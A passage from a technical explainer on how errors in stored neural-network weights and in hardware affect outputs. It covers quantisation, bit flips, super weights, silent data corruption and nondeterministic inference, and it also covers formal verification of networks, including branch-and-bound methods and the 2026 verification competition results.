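s = largest absolute weight in the group / (2^(b − 1) − 1)

q = w / s, rounded to the nearest whole number

Here b is the number of bits. With 8 bits and a largest weight of 1, the step is 1/127. The example network's weights of 1 and −1 become 127 and −127 exactly, but 0.5 falls halfway between two steps. If it rounds up to 64, the network uses 0.504, and the output for (1, 0.5) is 1.008. With 4 bits the step is 1/7, so 0.5 rounds up to 0.571 and the output is 1.143.

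A single very large weight makes rounding much coarser for the rest of its group. If the largest weight in a group is 100, the 8-bit step is 0.79. A weight of 0.5 then becomes 0.79, and any weight between -0.39 and 0.39 becomes zero. Developers therefore use separate steps for small groups of weights, or store the largest weights more precisely.

Considerable rounding can leave average accuracy almost unchanged. Rahaman and colleagues overwrote low-order bits in the less sensitive layers of several image classifiers with other data, and accuracy on the CIFAR test images stayed the same to two decimal places. But a steady average can hide negative flips after rounding, as it can after further training, so developers need to compare the answers one by one. Inputs with small margins are most at risk.

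### One flipped bit

Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, but a flipped bit can move it much further. Computers usually store negative whole numbers in two's complement. In an 8-bit number, the highest bit, called the sign bit, then counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so flipping the sign bit changes 127 to −1. The table shows the example network's output for (1, 0.5) when one bit flips in the weight from h1 to y and the other weights stay exact.

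| Flipped bit | Stored number | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 127 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest | 126 | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| The one worth 8 | 119 | 0.937 | 0.953 |
| The one worth 64 | 63 | 0.496 | 0.622 |
| Sign bit | −1 | −0.008 | 0.244 |

Floating-point formats behave differently because they store a sign, an exponent that gives the number's size as a power of two, and a mantissa that gives its digits. Flipping the sign bit turns 1 into −1. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit of a 32-bit 0.5 changes it by about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Flipping the top exponent bit raises the exponent by 128 and turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In the common 16-bit format FP16, which has a shorter exponent, the same fault turns 0.5 into 32,768.

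Yayla and Kumar point out that a bit flip in a quantised weight can only produce another value within the quantised range, which limits the damage. But the error can also be harder to notice, because an output of 0.244 looks like any other, whereas 1.7 × 10³⁸ is obviously wrong.

### Whether networks degrade gracefully

People have long claimed that neural networks tolerate damage because they spread their work over many units. In *Correctness of NNs*, a message to an online discussion group, Lambert (1992) wrote that if a cell fails or a connection breaks, "the degradation of the response to each input is slight". The computer scientist William Armstrong (1992) disagreed the next day in *Re: Correctness of NNs*, arguing that one could construct cases in which a single wrong connection disrupts a whole network, for instance if a weight into an output unit acts as if it were twice its correct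 value.

The example network is such a case. Doubling the weight from h1 to y raises the output for (1, 0.5) from 1 to 1.75, and setting any one of the six weights to zero changes that output by 0.25 to 0.75. But with only six weights, each one has a large effect. In a unit with 10,000 inputs of similar importance, losing one connection would change the sum by about 0.01%. Lambert's claim therefore depends on whether large networks distribute their computation evenly across their weights.

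Some language models do not tolerate errors in certain weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set individual weights of Llama-7B to zero and found that one of its about 7 billion weights, in an early layer, was indispensable.

| Weights set to zero | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.7 |
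| The "super weight" | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other very large weights | 69.2% | 6.1 |

The super weight matters because it produces an exceptionally large value in the output of its layer, although it is not the largest weight in the model. This value then passes unchanged through the remaining layers. Restoring it by hand, with the weight still at zero, brought accuracy back to only about 50%, so the loss of this value explains part of the damage. Removing the super weight also raised the probability of common words such as "the". After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

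Small errors in the same weight do little harm. Yu and colleagues found that making super weights somewhat larger even improved accuracy slightly. Tolerance of small errors therefore does not show that a network would survive losing the weight. Flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight can effectively remove it, because a stored 127 becomes −1, which is almost zero.

Later studies confirmed the effect, but not for every model. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified in five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five. In five other models they zeroed weights chosen by size, which had no measurable effect. This shows that size is a poor guide to importance, but those models may still have super weights elsewhere.

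Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a few weights made every tested model of this kind produce repetitive, uninformative text. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) tested four such models and found the effect only in Qwen3-MoE. He suggests that training which spreads work evenly between experts makes a single indispensable weight less likely, but he lacked the means to test this.

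The damage can also be sudden. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, switched off whole neurons in 21 language models, starting with those most sensitive to noise in the input. When a 70-billion-weight model was asked for the capital of France, the probability that it answered "Paris" was 74% with one neuron off, 46% with two and 0.0005% with three. An extrapolation from the first two failures would have greatly underestimated the effect of the third.

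The damage from random errors in image classifiers is similarly concentrated. Rahaman and colleagues flipped bits in one layer at a time. In every network they studied, a few early or narrow layers containing few of the weights were fragile, while the large late layers, which contained most of the weights, were robust. They also cite a measurement showing that ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet stays near normal only up to about two wrong bits in 10 million, or about 40 of the 200 million bits that store the network's weights in 8-bit form.

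Lambert was therefore right about most weights, and experiments that break weights at random will usually support him. A single random fault has about one chance in 7 billion of hitting the super weight of Llama-7B. In floating-point formats, a flip in the wrong bit is a greater danger. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, which has the same exponent range as 32-bit numbers, one random flip in 16 hits the top exponent bit and can make an ordinary weight large enough to outweigh everything else in the sum. Attackers can also flip bits deliberately, and a few well-chosen flips do far more harm than the same number of random ones.

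### Processors that silently compute wrong results

A processor can also return a wrong result without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. The usual cause is a chip defect that appears only with certain data, temperatures or voltages, or after months of wear. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older problem of bits flipped by radiation. At one fault per thousand devices, a cluster of 16,000 processors would contain about 16 faulty ones.

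Silent corruption regularly affects large training runs, according to operators' figures. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to it in 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta for a training job on about 32,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Silent corruption or results that were not valid numbers caused 37 of the 678 unexpected interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but finding the cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million.

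New hardware can bring new faults. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), the training-failure rate on Meta's new AMD processors fell by more than half from its peak after engineers dealt with several problems, including silent corruption.

Interruptions reveal only the errors that somebody noticed. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre GPU. Only 1.01% of the silently wrong results were infinite or not a number, which software detects most easily. Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip events involved a single bit, so experiments that flip one bit at a time represent these faults poorly.

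*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes training on servers that an operator had taken out of use because of such defects. Wrong values were infrequent on average, but some were off by large factors. Later updates may correct a small error, because each gradient is computed from the current weights. Meta considers this self-correction inadequate in most realistic cases. A faulty processor that keeps computing wrong gradients sends them to all the others, so training appears to continue while the weights drift away from the values they should have reached.

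*Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) cites experiments in which permanent faults distorted weights without any visible anomaly in the loss. A saved copy of such a network would also contain the distorted weights.

A faulty processor can make a trained network give wrong answers even when its weights are correct. Meta notes that one such device may affect thousands of users and that detecting small deviations requires extensive debugging.

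Software faults can have the same effect. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September. Nobody could have found any of these bugs by inspecting the weights. One was an error in the compiler, the program that translates the model's calculations into machine instructions. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ (2025).

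### Why identical weights can give different outputs

Outputs can vary even if no component is faulty, because computers round the result of each addition, so the total can depend on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

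A network adds thousands of products for each unit, and a GPU divides that work among many small processors. The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. The number of other users' requests in a batch varies, and, as *LLM-42* (2026) explains, the software divides up a sum differently for batches of different sizes. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejects the common explanation that the order depends on which processor happens to finish first, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gave identical results 1,000 times.

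These small differences can change a language model's text when two tokens have almost equal scores. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the answer may then diverge. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also reports that running one prompt 1,000 times produced 80 different answers, even though the model always chose its most probable token. With software that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

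Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how the number format affects this. They ran a model with half a billion weights on the same text, first alone and then in a batch of 32, and compared the most probable token at 32,640 positions. Running the text alone a second time gave identical results.

| Format | Mantissa bits | Tokens that changed in the batch |
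|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 320 |
| FP16 | 10 | 45 |
| 32-bit | 23 | 0 |

The smallest changes in the scores were 8 times as large in bfloat16 as in FP16, as expected given that bfloat16 has three fewer mantissa bits. In a similar FP16 run, all 62 changed tokens occurred where the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of positions.

A low rate of change per token still affects many long answers. If 0.2% of tokens changed independently, about 55% of 400-token answers would contain at least one change. On a set of mathematics problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of answers differed between the single run and the batch.

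Changing the hardware has a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Accuracy varied between them even though the models always chose the most probable token, and the variation was larger for models that write out their reasoning. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation in token probabilities nearly disappeared.

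A frozen network is therefore a fixed function only in exact arithmetic, or on a computer that always performs the same operations in the same order. A reproducibility test can easily miss variation in the outputs. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found none with texts of 512 tokens at any batch size they tried, but with texts of 384 tokens, more than half of the score gaps changed in batches of 8 or 16. Test results support claims about the combination of weights, hardware, software and load that the testers used.

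### Error-correcting codes

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits that it calculates from the data. If a few bits flip, the data and the check bits no longer match, and the pattern of mismatches shows which bits flipped. The check bits take up memory and use energy, although most of a network's bits need little protection.

Rahaman and colleagues therefore protect only the high-order bits in the most sensitive layers, and store the check bits in low-order bits elsewhere in the network. Each block of 48 protected bits can recover from up to 12 errors. An unprotected ResNet-18 did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10 when 8% of the bits were wrong. With protection, it still classified 93.1% of images correctly when 12% of the bits were wrong, compared with about 95% without errors. The perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 7.95 with 6% of the bits wrong, whereas unprotected models of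 that size had perplexities in the hundreds or higher at every error rate tested.

These results assume that errors occur only in the protected layers, not in those that hold the check bits. If errors occurred in both, a block of about 127 data and check bits would contain 15 errors on average at the 12% rate, more than the code can correct. In one experiment, some of the check bits for Qwen2.5-7B were in layers exposed to errors. With 6% of the bits wrong, the model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.9% to 51.9%.

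Error rates of several per cent are far higher than ordinary memory produces, but they are relevant to devices that run memory at reduced voltage to save energy. Error-correcting memory does not help when a processor reads the right weights but multiplies them wrongly. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that silent corruption bypasses error-correcting codes.

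### Checking calculations and processors

A range check rejects values that are too large to be plausible. A limit of 2 on the size of each weight in the example network would catch the 1.7 × 10³⁸ produced by an exponent flip, but not the −0.008 produced by an 8-bit sign flip. Checking only for infinite or invalid numbers would have caught about 1% of the silent errors that Tung and colleagues simulated.

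More elaborate checks compare values with what the rest of the calculation implies. *TrainSDC* (2026) tests two such checks, one of which recomputes part of the attention calculation. When either check raises an alarm, the computer repeats the step before changing the weights. The checks caught 71.2% of the injected faults in a small Llama model and 62.9% in a small Qwen model, with one false alarm in 1,628 steps. For faults that corrupted only ten values, the detection rates were 43.4% and 40.9%.

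A checksum can test a whole layer with little extra work. For the input (1, 0.5), the sums entering h1 and h2 in the example network are 0.75 and 0.5, which add up to 1.25. The same total can be calculated by first adding the weights from each input. These add up to 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for x1 and 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for x2, so the total is 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. If the two totals differ, something went wrong. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* points out that in training, if the computer stores the results in bfloat16, ordinary rounding also makes the totals differ and can hide a real fault.

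Operators also test the processors themselves. Meta runs short tests alongside normal work, which cover all its machines within days, and longer tests during maintenance, which cover them all in 45 to 60 days. Meta (2022) reported that within 15 days the short tests found 70% of the faults that the maintenance tests might take about six months to find. Only the maintenance tests could find the other 30%. Salpekar and colleagues run the same training steps on many servers, using software that always performs the operations in the same order. Any server whose weights differ from the others' must therefore have miscalculated.

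### Training for wider margins

Developers can also train a network to tolerate errors instead of preventing them. Yayla and Kumar subtract a fixed amount m from the correct class's score when they calculate the loss:

loss = −ln [ e^(z_c − m) / (e^(z_c − m) + sum of e^(z) over the other classes) ]

Here z is a score and z_c is the score of the correct class. If three classes have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the first is correct, the ordinary cross-entropy is 0.41. With m = 1 it is 0.86, so training keeps widening the gap even though the answer is already right. The method also caps the scores, which gives the margin a fixed scale.

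This raised accuracy by 15.3 percentage points in the best case Yayla and Kumar highlight, a clothing-image classifier with 4-bit weights and 1% of its bits wrong. The benefit depended on the network and the number of bits, and margins larger than the best setting often reduced accuracy when there were no errors.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used a similar idea to reduce run-to-run differences. They added a penalty whenever a language model's two highest scores were closer together than twice the largest shift they normally measured. The penalty reduced the number of changed tokens by 35% and the share of answers that differed from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The shifts stayed the same size, so the remaining near-ties could still change. Guaranteeing a particular answer would require a proof that its margin exceeds any shift the permitted errors could cause.

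## Proving properties of a network with fixed weights

A verifier is a program that takes a network's fixed weights, a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that every input in the set gives an output that meets the condition. For example, the condition might be that a classifier's answer never changes across the set. Tests cannot prove this, because even a small range of real numbers contains infinitely many inputs, so the verifier calculates with all of them at once. It ends with a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

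### Straight-line pieces

A ReLU unit is active when its sum is positive and inactive when it is negative. Once we know which units are active, the rest of the network is only multiplication by fixed weights and addition, so the output is a linear (straight-line) function of the inputs. The example network has two hidden units and therefore four such pieces:

| h1 | h2 | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
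| Active | Active | x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 > x2 | x1 |
| Active | Inactive | x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 < x2 | 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 |
| Inactive | Active | x1 + x2 < 0 and x1 > x2 | 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | x1 + x2 < 0 and x1 < x2 | 0 |

Finding the largest output within one piece is easy. A linear function on a region with straight edges reaches its maximum at a corner, and standard methods find that corner quickly even with thousands of inputs. The difficulty is the number of pieces, which can double with each added unit. A network with n hidden units may therefore have up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units of an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network. Many of these patterns never occur, but a verifier has to determine which ones.

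### Why no method is known to be fast on every network

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete if the conditions on its inputs and outputs are linear. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one forward pass, but finding one can be as hard as solving any problem in NP, a large class for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

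The proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is to choose which variables are true so that all of its clauses, such as "a or b or not c", are true at once.

1. Give the network one input for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false.
2. For the clause "a or b or not c", compute 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))). The result is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true, and 0 if none is.
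3. Add up the results for all the clauses. The output can equal the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution.

A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. The proof must also restrict the inputs to 0 or 1, because a network accepts any number in between. The condition Katz and colleagues give for this also allows 0.5, but the proof is easy to repair by requiring ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) to equal 0.5 for each input x. Between 0 and 1, this is true only at 0 and 1.

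The theorem is about the worst case, so quick proofs may still exist for particular networks and sets of inputs. Verifiers look for these by first calculating bounds that take little compute but may be too wide.

### Interval bounds

The method that needs the least computation tracks a lower and an upper limit on each unit's value through the network. It finds the highest possible sum entering a unit by using the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. It finds the lowest possible sum by doing the opposite. ReLU then turns any negative limit into zero.

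Suppose each input of the example network may differ by up to 0.1 from its value in (1, 0.5), so x1 is between 0.9 and 1.1 and x2 is between 0.4 and 0.6. We want to prove that the output is below 1.15 for all such inputs.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65 | 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.85 |
| h2 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7 |
| y | 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.8 | 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.2 |

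The method proves that every output is between 0.8 and 1.2, but not that every output is below 1.15. This is because it does not track how the two hidden units depend on each other. x2 must be 0.6 for h1 to reach 0.85 and 0.4 for h2 to reach 0.7, so no single input does both. In a deep network, this imprecision can build up from layer to layer until the limits are too wide to be useful.

### Linear bounds

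Linear bounds keep the connection by carrying formulas in the inputs instead of plain numbers. The table shows that the sums entering h1 and h2 are positive for every permitted input, so both units are active throughout and

y = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5·(x1 − x2) = x1

The output therefore ranges from 0.9 to 1.1, which proves that it stays below 1.15. The same calculation proves that the network is wrong for every input in the set, because the intended rule, 2·x1, gives at least 1.8. A proof establishes only the stated condition, and "below 1.15" poorly described what the network was meant to compute.

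The calculation is exact here because both units are stable, which means that their sums do not change sign anywhere in the set. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, describe unstable units as the main source of imprecision in this kind of analysis. If the sum z entering a unit lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, no single linear formula gives ReLU(z). The verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

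a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u × (z − l) / (u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. For the lower line, any slope from 0 to 1 is valid, and a verifier can adjust the slopes to get the tightest result. Some verifiers do this by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights.

### Branch-and-bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases. If x2 is exactly 0.5 and x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the sum entering h2 ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, so its sign is undecided. Splitting the range at x1 = 0.5 separates the two cases. In the lower half, h2 is inactive and y = 0.5·x1 + 0.25 ranges from 0.45 to 0.50. In the upper half, h2 is active and y = x1 ranges from 0.50 to 0.60. The exact range of y is therefore 0.45 to 0.60.

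Interval bounds happen to give the same range in this case, because h1 and h2 are both largest at x1 = 0.6. The split becomes useful if x2 may also vary between 0.4 and 0.6:

| Method | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.70 |
| Linear bounds, no split | 0.65 |
| Linear bounds, one split on h2 | 0.60 |

Without the split, the upper line for h2 is 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.1, so y is at most 0.75·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 0.05, which can reach 0.65. With the split, y is x1 in one case and the average of the inputs in the other, and neither can exceed 0.6. Only the bound in the bottom row proves that the output is below 0.62.

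Branch-and-bound repeats this as often as necessary:

1. Calculate bounds for the current set of inputs. If they prove the condition, this part is finished.
2. Otherwise, search the set for a counterexample. If there is one, the condition is false and the work is over.
3. If neither succeeds, choose an undecided unit, or a range of inputs to cut in two, and treat the two cases separately.

If the verifier splits on units, each split fixes one more unit. After at most n successive splits, all n units are fixed and the remaining problem is linear. The method therefore always reaches an answer in principle, but it may have to work through 2ⁿ cases. In practice it succeeds when good bounds settle most cases early.

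Reluplex, a verifier built by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints. It temporarily allows a unit's output to differ from what ReLU would give, then tries to correct it. It considers the unit's active and inactive cases separately only if it cannot resolve the difference otherwise. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex proved several properties of ACAS Xu networks with 300 hidden units, for example that they always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. It also found an input for which another property did not hold.

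Proofs took much longer for larger input sets. For one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 alters the advice, but about four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1.

### The 2026 verification competition

Developers of verifiers compare their tools every year on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,373 cases in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the cases by combining linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 92%. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

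Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, solved all 186 ACAS Xu cases within a limit of 116 seconds per case. In the original experiments, some of these cases took days or did not finish. Other networks remain much harder. The table shows the winner's results on six sets of cases.

| Networks | Weights | Proved | Counterexample found | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
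| Small vision transformers | up to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, weights mostly 1 or −1 | up to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | up to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Hardest certified-training cases | not given | 27 | 11 | 22 |

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best verifiers can prove properties of networks with more than a million neurons, such as robustness to small changes in the input. The limit of a few thousand neurons that people sometimes cite is out of date. The paper still describes networks of more than a few million neurons as a challenge.

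The number of weights is also a poor guide to difficulty. The winner solved every case for VGG16, but only 62% of those for transformers with less than a thousandth as many weights. The number of undecided units matters more, and it depends on both the network and the set of inputs. Some of the VGG16 cases change only a single pixel, which probably leaves most units stable. There were also only 18 VGG16 cases, so solving them all does not show that VGG16 is easy to verify in general.

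The bottom row of the table comes from a set chosen to be hard. Its 60 cases include 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds during preparation, and another 18 that had taken it more than 100 seconds. The best result of 63% is therefore not a typical success rate. The organisers drew the set from 60,000 cases, and α,β-CROWN had run out of time on about 5% of them.

### Certified accuracy

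Those 60,000 cases also give the networks' certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under attack, and tests with adversarial examples cannot give such a limit. The developers used certified training, which includes calculated bounds in the loss so that weight updates also make the network easier to verify.

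| Images | Largest change per colour value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
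| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The standard CIFAR-10 network for changes of 8/255 classified 57.2% of the unaltered images correctly, but the verifier could prove that it stayed correct under attack on only 35.5%. A faster verifier could raise that figure to at most 36.8%, even if it proved every undecided case. On at least 20% of the images, the network classified the original correctly but the verifier found a permitted change that made it wrong.

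For changes of 2/255, the verifier's speed matters much more. The wide network's true accuracy under attack could be from 60.3% to 74.6%, and the standard network's from 66.0% to 72.6%, so the proofs don't show which is more robust.

The networks with proofs are also much less accurate on ordinary images than the best networks without them. For changes of 8/255, the best adversarially trained network in Bunzel's collection was right on 93.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with at most 57.7% for the networks in the table.

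### When the verifier is wrong

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Because wrong answers are dangerous, the competition deducts 150 points for each and awards only 10 for a correct one. Eight of the 13 tools nevertheless gave at least one answer that was wrong or came without a valid counterexample:

| Tool | Cases solved | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
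| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| n2v | 1,677 | 0 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

These counts do not separate false proofs, which could make an unsafe network look safe, from faulty counterexamples, which only raise a false alarm. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the step that wrote them out.

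A zero in the right-hand column doesn't show that a tool is free of errors either. For most cases nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT received credit for proofs in all 200 vision-transformer cases, while α,β-CROWN received credit for only 123. ACT may be better at transformers, or some of its proofs may be false. Other tools are unlikely to expose any false proofs on this set, because its designers removed the images for which an attack had found a counterexample.

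The competition also counted some answers as proofs when they were not. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and searches for the extremes. If it finds no violation, it may report that the condition holds, though its developer acknowledges that this conclusion is not sound. On 59 cases from a controller for taxiing aircraft, its answers agreed with proofs by other tools, but an applicant who had used only SobolBox would have had good test results without a proof.

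Verifiers can be tested on cases with known answers. One set of such cases consists of 100 networks built from logic puzzles, as in the proof of NP-completeness. Four tools solved all of them, but SuperSimple gave 14 wrong or unsupported answers. A verifier can also write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. Ladner and colleagues describe such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

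### Exact mathematics and computer arithmetic

Most verifiers prove statements about exact real numbers, but computers round. For inputs within 0.1 of (1, 0.5), the example network's output is at most 1.1 in exact arithmetic, although a computer could return slightly more. The weaker condition that the output is below 1.15 leaves a margin of 0.05, which is far larger than any rounding error in such a small network.

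Rounding can also break a property that seems obvious. SoftSign, a function some networks use instead of ReLU, divides x by 1 + |x|, so in exact arithmetic its output rises whenever x does. Manino and colleagues give an example in 32-bit arithmetic where the output falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. They report that such discrepancies in neural networks are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that verifiers produce.

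The competition's organisers had to allow for this when they checked counterexamples, which they ran on a fixed version of standard software. If the output violated the condition only when they allowed an error of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample kept its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. Different software or hardware might classify such a borderline case differently.

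One solution is to calculate bounds that allow for rounding error, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. Another is to verify the code that actually runs. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code in C, the largest of which had 170,000 weights. On average, the tools gave the correct answer in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and no answer in most of the others, so roughly a fifth of the definite answers were wrong. For now, engineers can prove properties of large networks in idealised arithmetic, or try to prove properties of the real code for much smaller ones.

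### Tasks without a written specification

ACAS Xu is a favourable case for verification because its five inputs are physical quantities, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft, so the engineers who designed the system could write down what the network must do. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) quotes one of the engineers' requirements: if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not report that there is no conflict.

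Nobody can precisely define, in mathematical terms, every possible image of a runway, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the same is usually true of the inputs a network will meet in use. Developers therefore prove instead that the network's answer does not change within small regions around known examples. Such a proof does not cover a runway photographed from a new angle, and if an example's label is wrong, it proves that the network is consistently wrong nearby.

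Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, show how much a specification can achieve when there is a good model of the surroundings. Their network chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. The network's inputs are the current concentration, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. For a patient whose current concentration is within the safe limit, the network must satisfy

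current concentration + highest rise caused by the new dose ≤ safe limit

In the researchers' model of the body, the rise in concentration is proportional to the dose, so the condition is linear and an ordinary network verifier can check it. The proof assistant Rocq then checks the argument that extends this result over time. If the concentration is within the limit at one dose, the condition keeps it there until the next, when the same argument applies again. The guarantee therefore covers any number of doses, although the verifier checked only one decision.

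The guarantee depends on a simplified model that treats the body as one uniform volume, and the researchers trained the network on synthetic data. The guarantee covers only overdoses, so a network that always chose a dose of zero would meet the specification but leave the infection untreated.

### Proofs that allow for errors in the weights

A verifier can assign ranges to the weights as well as to the inputs. Suppose the input to the example network is exactly (1, 0.5), but each weight may be wrong by up to 0.01. Then h1 is between 0.735 and 0.765, h2 is between 0.485 and 0.515, and the output is between 0.965 and 1.035. The sensitivity rule used the slopes at the original weights to estimate a change of about 0.035. The interval calculation guarantees bounds on the output for every combination of weight errors in the range.

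In larger networks the ranges widen quickly, because each layer multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain inputs. ModelStar, a method by Zubair and colleagues, limits this by tracking how each weight error affects later layers. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested it in *NNV3* on a network with five hidden layers that recognises handwritten digits. They let all the weights in one layer vary by up to 0.2% of that layer's range, which corresponds to rounding to 8 bits. For one of the layers, ModelStar proved that these changes could not alter the classification of 69 out of 100 images, compared with 13 for an older method. It is unknown whether they could alter the other 31, because the bounds may have been too loose to prove that they couldn't.

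These results cover errors in only one layer at a time, whereas quantisation usually rounds the weights in every layer. ModelStar can handle several layers, but its bounds are then no longer exact at the start and the calculation takes longer.

A flipped bit needs different treatment because it can change a weight by a large amount. The simplest approach is to verify a separate copy of the network for every possible flip. The example network in 8-bit form has 48 stored bits, so it needs 48 proofs. A network with a million weights would need 8 million, and many more if two weights could be wrong at once.

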